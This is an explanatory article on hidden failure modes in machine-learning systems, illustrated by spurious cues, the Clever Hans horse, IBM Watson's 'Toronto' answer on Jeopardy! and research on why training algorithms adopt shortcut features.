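# Hidden failure modes in machine-learning systems: how a mostly reliable model can rest on a spurious association

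## What is a hidden failure mode?

A hidden failure mode is a systematic error in a machine-learning system that occurs only on certain kinds of input and that the system's supervisors have not noticed. Supervisors here are the people responsible for the system, including its developers, managers, reviewers and auditors. A system with such a fault can still be right most of the time. IBM's Watson, for example, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 despite answering "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Often the cause is that the system learned to depend on something that accompanied the right answer in its training examples but was not part of the question.

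### Training, testing and deployment

Nobody knows how to describe well what happiness sounds like, so programmers who want software to pick out happy voices train it on examples. They collect recordings, pay people to label each one as happy or not, and run a training procedure on the labelled recordings. The procedure starts with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It feeds in a recording, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the output would be closer next time. After many thousands of these steps, the function with its final parameters is the model. Nobody specifies which properties of the sound it should use. A cue is any feature of the input that the model uses to reach its answer, such as a rising pitch, a laugh or the hum of one particular microphone.

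A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back other examples to test it. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) describes the usual division, in which developers fit the parameters on a training set, choose between designs on a development set, and leave an evaluation set, or held-out test set, untouched until the end. They often report the model's average accuracy on this last set, which is the share of test cases it answers correctly.

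After deployment, a model runs on inputs that nobody has labelled, and its test score serves as a forecast of how well it will do. The forecast is only as good as the match between the test cases and the new inputs. Ferrer and colleagues therefore want the test set to resemble the conditions of use as closely as possible, including the microphones and the background noise. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives in use. Moving a speech system to a clinic with different microphones is enough to cause one.

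### Spurious associations

A spurious association is a link between an input feature and the right answer that holds in the available data but is not part of the task and can break elsewhere. Ferrer and colleagues give an example from medical speech research, where staff often record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another. A model meant to detect an illness from the voice can then get the right answer by identifying the room. One way to check for this is to train a second model on only the silent parts of the recordings. If it does better than chance, some property of the recording conditions is correlated with the diagnosis.

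The line between spurious and legitimate associations is not always sharp. An illness may really be more common among older people, which makes age informative, but a clinic would hardly want a voice model that only estimates the speaker's age. Ferrer and colleagues do not rule such associations out, but they recommend comparing the voice model with a simple one that uses only the speakers' age, gender and accent, to show how much the voice adds. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition in which the spurious feature is "non-predictive" of the label. That wording is loose, because the feature does predict the label within the training data, sometimes extremely well, which is why a model learns it.

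The effect is easy to measure in an artificial case. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added the sound of a cough to every recording labeled "happy" in a standard collection of emotional speech, and to no others. They trained a model on four of the recording sessions and tested it on the fifth. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen happy recording above a randomly chosen other one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC for "happy" was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs added. Anyone who saw only these scores would deploy the second model, even though a cough has nothing to do with happiness and the advantage would presumably vanish for speakers who don't cough when they are happy.

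The same case shows why it helps to think in subgroups. A subgroup (the technical literature also says "slice") is a set of inputs that share some property, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Ye and colleagues form groups by pairing each label with each value of the spurious feature, which for the coughs gives four:

- happy with a cough
- happy without a cough
- another emotion with a cough
- another emotion without a cough

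The researchers altered the data so that nearly all happy examples had a cough and nearly all examples of other emotions did not. A model that only detects coughs fails on the other two combinations, happy without a cough and another emotion with one. In most real data sets these combinations are rare but present, so a developer who had the labels could compute worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. It can be far below the average accuracy.

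A model that recognises happiness and a model that recognises coughs would both do well on the altered recordings, and their results would differ only on new ones. This is called underspecification, which means that many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

Many models also attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right, so a well-calibrated model is right on about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the set of cases. A cough detector could be well calibrated on the altered recordings but confidently wrong about a cheerful speaker with clear lungs.

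### Errors of other kinds

Some of a learned system's errors are random rather than the result of a hidden failure mode. A door slams or a speaker mumbles, and the model misjudges that recording while getting similar ones right. These errors share no property that would let anyone predict the next one. By contrast, a model that relies on coughs to identify happy speakers makes predictable errors, because it is wrong every time a happy speaker doesn't cough.

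A coding bug makes a program do something its programmer did not intend, and a programmer can in principle find it by reading the code. In the cough case, reading the training code would reveal no error, because the procedure fit the labels as its designers intended. The dependence on coughs is in the model's parameters. Bugs can still create spurious associations. For example, if a faulty script saves patients' recordings at a slightly lower volume than everyone else's, a model can learn to use volume. Correcting the script fixes the next data set but does not change the model already trained on the faulty one.

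A known limitation may produce the same errors as a hidden failure mode. If the makers of a dictation program state that it does not handle Scottish accents, its errors on Scottish speakers are systematic and confined to a subgroup, but buyers can plan around them. "Hidden" therefore describes what the supervisors know, and an error stops being hidden once someone finds it and tells the others.

The fault therefore also exists before the model gives its first wrong answer. *Model Science* (2025) uses the phrase "right for the wrong reason" for models that make correct predictions from misleading patterns. Each time the cough detector correctly labels a happy recording, it uses the same rule that could later fail. The first wrong answer may come on the first day of deployment, after several years, or, if the inputs never change, not at all.

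### Clever Hans

Researchers have named this condition after a horse. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes how the horse, Hans, answered questions before visitors in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent about four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and number cards, much as he would have taught a child. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add two-fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine-tenths. Von Osten charged no admission and let strangers question Hans in his absence. Hans answered a number of their questions correctly too, which was strong evidence against a trick.

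That September a group of thirteen, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched von Osten at work. Different members watched his head, eyes and hands, and the group reported that it could find no signal. The group had set out to determine whether anybody was cheating. It did not judge whether the horse could think, though many newspaper readers supposed that it had, and it recommended a proper investigation.

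Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, carried out that investigation between 13 October and 29 November 1904, although the test is usually dated to 1907, when his book appeared in German. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which earlier demonstrations had mostly not done. In one series he showed the horse number cards that nobody else present could see, and alternated these trials with ordinary ones to rule out tiredness or a strange situation as the cause of errors. Hans was right in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8 per cent of 49 when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He was right in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total.

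So the horse needed something from the questioner, and tests with blinders showed that he needed to see it. The tests were nearly misleading because the first proper blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. He answered 72 per cent of those correctly, so anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would conclude that sight did not matter. With larger blinders, Hans answered 89 per cent of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he certainly could not.

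Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of them knew they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20 times. When he asked for three plus four, he got 14. This is stronger evidence than Hans's failures alone because it shows that Pfungst could get any answer he wanted by changing only the cue.

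Pfungst suggests that the horse probably learned to attend to heads because of how von Osten rewarded it. Von Osten gave it bread and carrots for correct counts. The pins, balls and spoken words varied from lesson to lesson, and the only reliable sign of the correct tap was von Osten's own small movement of relief. The food he meant as a reward for counting therefore also rewarded the horse for watching him.

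By the end of 1904, people had noticed that Hans did badly when the questioner did not know the answer. His admirers said the sensitive animal perceived the questioner's ignorance and lost respect for him. When Hans was off by one tap, he seemed to have miscounted, but the questioner had moved too early or too late. Von Osten only asked Hans questions on what he had taught him. Stumpf regretted that von Osten had not asked for the cube root of 729, which he had never taught the horse. Hans would very likely have got it right if he could see a questioner who knew the answer.

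In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect now means strong performance that comes from task-irrelevant features correlated with the labels, according to *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an example from 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The comparison with Hans is good but not exact. Pfungst could remove Hans's cue by keeping the person who gave it ignorant of the answer, whereas a copyright tag is part of the picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the tag is commonly in the test pictures too.

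The first question is why training can produce a model that relies on an accidental cue instead of learning the task. Von Osten rewarded correct counting and got a horse that watched people's heads, and something similar happens when a training procedure rewards correct labels. The second question is why the people responsible for a system, who have every reason to look, fail to see what it depends on. Thousands of spectators, including experienced animal trainers, watched Hans without discovering his method, though a few dozen questions from someone who did not know the answers would have shown whether he could count.

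## Why did Watson answer "Toronto"?

In February 2011, Watson played two games of *Jeopardy!* against two of the show's great champions, Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter. At the end of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities", the contestants had to name the city whose largest airport "is named for a World War II hero" and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" Contestants must phrase every answer as a question, and the five question marks indicated low confidence, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*. Watson still won the match, with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600.

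A game of Jeopardy has two rounds of 30 clues, in six categories of five. After the host reads a clue, the first player to buzz in may answer, and gains or loses the clue's dollar value. Three of the 60 clues are Daily Doubles, which only the player who picks them can answer, after placing a bet. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue for everyone. The players see its category, write down their bets, and only then see the clue. Watson could therefore stay silent when unsure on most clues, but it had to answer Daily Doubles and Final Jeopardy.

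### How Watson chose its answers

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson's software, which IBM called DeepQA, worked a few months before the match. Watson had no internet connection during play. The team had loaded it with encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and added related text from the web.

In the first step, question analysis, Watson parsed the clue and looked for a word that indicated what type of thing the answer was. The team called this word the lexical answer type. In a clue about a chess "maneuver" that involves two pieces of the same colour, the lexical answer type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. The team found about 2,500 types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most common ones covered less than half of the sample. About 12 per cent of clues named no type and used only a word such as "it" or "this".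 The Chicago clue was one of these. It began with "Its largest airport", and the word "city" appeared only in the category title.

Next, Watson searched its library and collected several hundred candidate answers. The search was deliberately broad because no later step could recover an answer it had missed. For about 85 per cent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick filter then picked out roughly 100 candidates for closer study.

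For each of these, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the query, and more than 50 separate programs called scorers graded the evidence. In one of the team's examples, the clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson found a sentence saying that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts the words shared by clue and sentence gives both men the same score. Another, which compares grammatical structure, scores Nixon higher because he is the one who receives the pardon. Other scorers checked dates. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the dates fit Cervantes but not Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Still other scorers assessed geography, the reliability of the source and the candidate's popularity, or roughly how well known it is.

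The last step turned all these scores into one ranking. Watson first merged candidates that were the same thing under two names, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A model then combined each candidate's scores into a confidence, an estimate of the chance that the candidate was right. The simplest model of this kind multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Watson's version had several stages, with intermediate models for groups of related scores and different final models for different classes of question, such as puzzles. The team set the weights by training on old clues with known answers.

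The weights matter because a cue such as popularity can favour the wrong answer. One of the team's test clues was "Chile shares its longest land border with this country." The answer is Argentina, but a simple search engine favours Bolivia because its border dispute with Chile is often in the news. Watson also gave Bolivia a high popularity score, but Argentina scored better on geography, supporting passages and source reliability, which together outweighed popularity. A system that used only popularity would have got this clue wrong, and would have kept making the same kind of mistake whenever the wrong country was more prominent in the news.

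A weight of this sort reflects how useful a score was across all the training clues. The model therefore relies on a score that usually helps, even for the occasional clue where it misleads, and nearly ignores a score that seldom helps, even when it would be decisive.

### The "U.S. Cities" clue

The category title was a cue of the second sort. Many *Jeopardy!* categories are jokes or puns, such as "tutu much", which was about ballet. Even a plain title can be a poor guide to the answer. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reports that David Ferrucci, who led the project, told the *New York Times* that past categories called "U.S. Cities" had answers that were countries, European cities, people or mayors. *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011) reports that Ferrucci explained on IBM's blog that category names "only weakly suggest" the answer,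 so Watson gave them little weight. The words "U.S. city" would have counted for more if they had been in the clue itself.

This explains why Watson did not rule Toronto out, but not why it ranked Toronto above Chicago. Ferrucci suggested that several small American Torontos contributed to the error, as did the Canadian city's baseball team, which plays in the American League. Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* adds from his post that "American" can also describe countries in Central and South America. These guesses are plausible, but Toronto doesn't fit the clue. Its main airport is named after a prime minister, Lester Pearson, and its smaller one after a First World War pilot, Billy Bishop. Watson's scorers must therefore also have failed to find good evidence for Chicago. The New Atlantis (2011) points out that nothing in the clue or the category was strongly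 and specifically linked to Chicago, so a keyword search would not have produced it. The clue's grammar probably added to the difficulty, because the second half omits "airport" and "is named", which the reader has to carry over from the first.

In Final Jeopardy, Watson also had no earlier answers to learn from, because the category has only one clue. In the ordinary rounds, it could use the answer revealed after each clue to infer what kind of answer the category called for. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) report in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* that Watson's accuracy improved by about 4 per cent between the first and the last clue of a category. The category title therefore matters more in Final Jeopardy, and a weight for the title fitted mainly to ordinary clues would be too low.

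IBM had a remedy but removed it, according to a second-hand account. Mike Moran, a marketing writer who had worked with the Watson researchers, asked them what went wrong and recounted it in The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* (2019). In his version, Watson at first used the category to restrict its answers, which would have eliminated Toronto and left Chicago. The team turned this restriction off because Watson got more answers right without it. According to Moran, they overlooked that the show never uses a joke as a Final Jeopardy category.

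Ferrucci supports part of this. Gianchandani (2011), in *Watson's Lead Developer*, reports a talk in which Ferrucci said that the team had tried strict filters early on and found that they did harm. When Watson kept failing to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", he had the team add a rule that the answer must be one of the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, because the rule excluded Ramadan. This is good evidence that IBM dropped restrictions because they made Watson miss correct answers, but it doesn't confirm that one particular restriction would have prevented the error in the match. Moran wrote eight years later and got the clue slightly wrong, swapping the hero and the battle. Since there are Torontos in the United States, a filter that only checked for the name of an American city might also have let "Toronto" through.

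Reports also disagree about how confident Watson was. Rashid gives about 30 per cent, and so does Heussner (2011), in *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy! Match*, but both took the figure from Ferrucci's blog post, so they count as one source. Gianchandani's report of the later talk gives 14 per cent for Toronto, 11 for Chicago and 10 for Omaha. These numbers are more likely to be right, because they appear to come from Watson's actual list of candidates. Before a Final Jeopardy clue appeared, Watson estimated its chance of answering correctly from the category title alone, and its bet depended on that estimate. Ferrucci gave the 30 per cent figure while explaining the bet, so it may be this earlier estimate. This is conjecture, but it would make both figures correct.

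Watson bet only $947. Players bet before they see the clue, so the bet can't have been small because Watson was unsure of its answer, as a report carried in Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* claimed. Watson's betting program started with the estimate based on the category title. It then simulated its opponents' bets and compared how each bet it could make would affect its chances in the match. The scores mattered a great deal in this calculation. Watson then had $36,681, to Rutter's $5,400 and Jennings's $2,400, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. With such a lead and another game to play, there was little reason to risk much on any category.

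The second game shows more clearly how the scores affected Watson's bets. *IBM's Watson 'Our New Computer Overlord' in 'Jeopardy'* (Rashid, 2011) reports that Watson bet $17,973 on the category "19th Century Novelists". This was the largest bet that guaranteed victory. Watson had $59,174 over the two games before the bet, and Jennings could reach $41,200 at most, so a wrong answer would still have left Watson ahead by one dollar. The size of the bet therefore need not reflect confidence in Victorian fiction. The $947 bet on "U.S. Cities" may well reflect some doubt about that category, but it is weak evidence of it.

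### Watson's other mistakes

The mistake most like "Toronto" came in the second game, in the category "Also on Your Computer Keys". The clue described a loose-fitting dress that hangs from the shoulders to below the waist. Watson answered "chemise", which fits the description but is not a computer key. The right answer was "shift". Watson again gave too little weight to the category when its first choice for the place "where the heart is" was "Home Is Where the Heart Is", though it did not buzz in on that clue.

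Unlike with "Toronto", Watson did not have to answer when it said "chemise". By default it buzzed only when its confidence was about 50 per cent or more, although the threshold could change with the state of the game. Rashid reports that its confidence was about 20 per cent or less on several clues in this category, but for "chemise" it must have been high enough to buzz. Ignoring the category could therefore lead Watson to a wrong answer without the low confidence it had in "Toronto".

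Other mistakes came from misreading what the clue asked for. One clue asked for the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "leg", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. Lieberman (2011) reports in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* that Ferrucci blamed the word "oddity", but Lieberman thinks the problem goes deeper. To recognise something as odd, a system must know what is normal, and people seldom write down what is normal. They are more likely to record that a gymnast had one leg than that he had two. A large collection of text is therefore a biased record of the world, and Watson could not tell whether a statement appeared in its text because it was typical or because it was strange.

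One clue about five paintings stolen in Paris asked for the "art period" in the museum's name, and Watson answered "Picasso". IEEE Spectrum noted that the right answer was on Watson's list, with a low probability. Watson may have ranked Picasso higher because his name occurs so often in writing about museums and theft. If so, a strong association outweighed the fact that Picasso is not an art period, much as a simpler system would have chosen Bolivia for its popularity over Argentina, which the geography supported.

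Watson's answer "Dorothy Parker" looks like a similar case. The clue quoted a 1959 *New Yorker* review, and the correct answer was the book it praised, the writing guide *The Elements of Style*. Parker was a writer with close ties to the magazine, so her name would appear near many of the clue's words, even though a person was the wrong type of answer. The clue referred to its answer only as "this", which gave Watson no lexical answer type, and it was a Daily Double, so Watson had to answer. Its confidence was 14 per cent for Parker and 10 per cent for the right answer, almost the same as for Toronto and Chicago. Two clues are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that clues without a type word were a weak spot when Watson had to answer.

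Watson's "1920s" error had a different cause. A clue in "Name the Decade" mentioned the first modern crossword and the introduction of Oreo cookies. Jennings said the twenties, and the host told him he was wrong. Watson then buzzed and gave the same answer. IBM had not given Watson its opponents' answers, so it could not rule out one that had already been rejected. No weight was wrong, and more training would not have helped. A reader pointed out the missing input beneath The New Atlantis's list of errors, and the author agreed that a simple rule would have been enough once Watson had it.

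The same list contains an answer of the wrong type that the host accepted. In the category "Beatles People", Watson responded to a lyric with "Maxwell's silver hammer", although the category asked for a person and the answer should have been Maxwell. Scoring Watson by the host's rulings would count this as a success, even though the error had the same cause as "chemise".

### How IBM tested Watson

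IBM tested Watson carefully. The team picked test clues at random from past games because, as Ferrucci explains in an article for *ASK Magazine*, people choosing clues themselves might favour the ones they thought Watson could answer. It measured progress on held-out test sets of more than 2,000 clues, ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, and built tools to analyse Watson's errors.

The team also used the errors to improve Watson. An early version faced a clue about a 1918 *New York Times* headline in which an exclamation point was warranted for the "end of" something. The correct answer was World War I, but Watson answered "a sentence". The team then made Watson give more weight to dates. This worked because the answer was ridiculous enough for people to notice and they could see which evidence Watson had neglected.

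IBM mainly measured the share of clues that Watson chose to answer and its precision, the share of those answers that were right. By 2010 Watson attempted 70 per cent of clues with about 85 per cent precision. Winning human players typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of clues in a game, with 85 to 95 per cent precision. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who could answer only when they won the race to the buzzer, but it did show that Watson was approaching the level of a champion.

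On 100 clues, those figures mean about 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 clues that Watson skipped. The skipped clues are the ones where its confidence was lowest, and they don't affect precision. Leaving them out is sensible for the ordinary rounds, where a player loses nothing directly by staying silent. But in Final Jeopardy Watson had to answer even when its confidence was 14 per cent, and the 85 per cent figure was not a forecast for that situation. IBM also recorded Watson's accuracy when it answered every clue, which was lower, but this too was an average over all kinds of clue.

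Final Jeopardy is one of the 61 clues in a game, so a random set of 2,000 clues would contain about 33 of them if IBM sampled them in proportion. If a software change made Watson ten percentage points worse on Final Jeopardy clues, it would lose about three answers out of 2,000, which lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Nobody would notice, because chance alone would move the score by about one point between sets. The drop would be hard to detect even if someone scored the 33 clues separately, since three extra mistakes could easily be bad luck.

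The same arithmetic makes Moran's story believable. Suppose the category restriction lowered Watson's accuracy by one percentage point on the 60 ordinary clues but raised it by ten points on the last one. With these invented numbers, switching the restriction off would raise average accuracy by about 0.8 points. A team that judged every change by the average would switch it off and correctly expect more right answers, but Watson would get worse at the one clue that all the players must answer and on which they can bet everything they have. Keeping the restriction for Final Jeopardy only would have been better. DeepQA already used separate models for different classes of question, so this would not have required a new design.

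Practice games were a more realistic test. Watson played 73 against former contestants between October 2009 and March 2010 and won 64 per cent of them. In the autumn of 2010 it played another 55 against much stronger players and won 71 per cent. IBM used clues from episodes the show had recorded but not yet broadcast, so the opponents could not have seen them. These games included everything the held-out sets left out, such as betting and forced answers, but they added only 128 Final Jeopardy clues, on subjects ranging from Shakespeare to geography. A fault that affected only clues with a literal category and no type word might have shown up a few times or not at all.

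IBM did study Final Jeopardy separately, but only to decide how much Watson should bet. It trained a model on Watson's results in thousands of past Final Jeopardy categories, using the words in their titles. Tesauro and colleagues give US Presidents, Shakespeare and US Cities as examples of categories in which Watson's confidence was unusually low. Their paper appeared three years after the match, so they may have chosen the last example with hindsight. But the model was in use before the match, and its training data were large enough to reveal a weakness that 33 clues could not.

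### How well the case fits

Watson's "Toronto" error is nearly the opposite of the cough detector's in the previous section, because Watson gave too little weight to a valid cue. What it had learned about category titles was true on average across the show, but it applied that average to a clue whose title was literal. The error therefore shows how a learned weight can fail on a subgroup, but it is a poor example of a spurious association. "Picasso" and "Dorothy Parker" are closer to that, if strong but irrelevant associations do explain those answers.

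It is also uncertain how hidden the fault was. Heussner reports that the answer puzzled even Watson's developers, which suggests that they had not foreseen this kind of mistake. Yet the betting model probably already reflected Watson's poor results in such categories. It lowered Watson's bets on that basis, which required no explanation of the weakness and left the part of Watson that answered questions unchanged.

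Watson's confidence in "Toronto" was only 14 per cent. If that estimate was good, about six in seven such answers would be wrong, so a single error was unsurprising. Tesauro and colleagues found Watson slightly overconfident around the 50 per cent mark. Moran points out that a person who saw Watson's list of candidates would have dismissed Toronto and chosen Chicago, and he thinks doctors should use such systems in this way. This defence works only when confidence is low, so it is weaker for "chemise", where Watson was confident enough to buzz. IBM was already planning medical products, which later included Watson for Oncology.

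The best example of a hidden failure mode in the Watson project never appeared on television. During development, one of the scientists sorted the test clues by date. Ferrucci says that Watson did worse on clues written after 2002. Around then, the show had started making its categories and clues quirkier and funnier to be more entertaining. Random samples mixed old and new clues, so the better results on the old ones partly hid the worse results on the new ones. Ferrucci does not say how large the drop was.

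This was a distribution shift within IBM's own test data. Each clue had a date, and the team had been scoring Watson on such clues all along, but nobody had compared its scores across years. Unlike Final Jeopardy, the newer clues were not a rare exception. Watson would face the newer style in its 2011 match, so its average score over all the years overestimated how well it was likely to do.

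## Why do learning algorithms adopt accidental associations?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its average error on the examples. An accidental cue can reduce that error as much as a legitimate one, so a model may come to depend on either. This does not explain why a model would use a spurious association when a better cue is available. Researchers have traced that to a bias towards simple cues, the slow correction of early training steps and the way hard examples are distributed in the data.

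### The training objective

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, write the standard objective as an average over the training examples. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

R(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the input of the i-th example, such as a recording, yᵢ is its label, and w stands for all the model's parameters. The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the model does on one example. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The sign Σ means adding up the losses of all n examples. The goal of training is to find the w that minimises R(w), which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect R(w) and then moves all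 the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at a time.

The formula includes inputs and labels but not the reason they go together. If coughs accompany happy voices in the training data, giving weight to coughs lowers R(w) just as giving weight to a cheerful tone does. Because R(w) is an average, a rule's failures on 5 examples in 100 raise it only slightly.

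Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, and nothing in them indicated that shape was the intended one. A standard three-layer network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. The result also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so according to the paper it could not have taken this shortcut.

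### The bias towards simple cues

When several cues fit the data, neural networks tend to use the simplest. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, where a feature is simpler if it needs fewer cuts to separate the classes. Suppose each input is a list of numbers. The first number is positive for every example of class A and negative for every example of class B, so one cut at zero separates the classes. The second number has five ranges that belong to A, B, A, B and A in turn, so it takes four cuts.

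The researchers built data with one simple, single-cut feature and 49 complex, four-cut features. Any one of these features was enough to determine the label. After training, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples to break their link with the labels. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing, but shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned to use the complex ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

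Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four common types of image network trained on these images relied entirely on the digits, although a network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, the simple feature gave the right answer only 95 per cent of the time, while each complex feature always did. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95 per cent. They got more than 98 per cent of the training examples right, presumably because they memorised many of those where the simple feature was wrong. So a network can rely on a less accurate feature even when a more accurate one would lower its error on new examples from the same source.

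Simplicity in this sense is only one thing that makes a cue easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated pictures, each containing a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, an image network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was more reliable. This may be why models often use the background of a photograph, which usually covers more pixels than the object. In simpler artificial data, Hermann and colleagues found little bias towards more available cues in linear models, which only multiply features by weights and add them up. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias, and it was stronger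 in deeper networks.

An easy cue can keep a network from learning a harder one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which neither number reveals on its own. The third number usually equals the label but plays no part in determining it. They prove that SGD picks up the third number first, and that its influence grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and by a wide margin, those examples have little loss left to drive further learning, so the network barely learns the real rule.

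In LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the third number matches the label and zero on the others. This holds even when there is enough data to learn the real rule if the spurious cue were absent. The proof assumes an extreme case in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. They have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the spurious cue.

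The training method also affects whether a model relies on a spurious association. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more similar rates, on pictures of handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because its bias towards prominent features led it to concentrate on the digit. When the pixel was bright, the same bias led SGD to concentrate on the pixel, and Muon did better.

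### Why a reliable cue is not enough

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because a model can use a spurious cue even when a valid one is just as simple and always right. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks and found two causes of this behavior, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

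Take 50 photographs of cows and 50 of camels. Most of the cows are on grass and most of the camels on sand, but five of each are on the other background. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model computes

score = a × shape + b × background

and answers "cow" if the score is positive and "camel" if it is negative. Shape is right in all 100 photographs and background in 90, so the best policy would be to set b to zero.

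**Statistical skew** comes from the first steps of training. The loss here is e^(−m), where m is the score for a cow and minus the score for a camel, so m is positive when the model is right. Both weights start at zero, so every photograph has the same loss and the same influence on the first step. With a step size of 1, this step raises a to 1, because shape always matches the label. Background matches the label 90 times out of 100, so b rises to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In general, this step raises b by (2p − 1)B, where p is the share of examples in which the background matches the label and B is the strength of the background signal.

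The model now classifies all 100 photographs correctly, but it will take a long time to stop depending on the background. The loss is 0.17 on each typical photograph and 0.82 on each exception. Each exception therefore has more influence, but there are only ten of them, so b keeps rising until the two groups balance, when b is about 1.10. After that, the background matters less only because a continues to grow, and this growth slows because the steps shrink along with the losses.

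| Training steps | Weight on shape (a) | Weight on background (b) | b divided by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| about 400 | 5.5 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| about 100,000 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| about 6 billion | 22.0 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and that it falls more slowly when the spurious association is stronger. Late in training, halving the ratio therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps. The ratio matters if backgrounds are more intense in use than in training. After one step, a cow on sand twice as vivid as any in training would score 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the model would call it a camel. After 400 steps, the sand would have to be more than five times as vivid for the model to make that mistake.

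To check whether this happens in neural networks, they built a set of pictures in which the spurious cue matched the label exactly half the time. They then duplicated the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contained no new information about the objects, but the networks trained on them depended more on the spurious cue.

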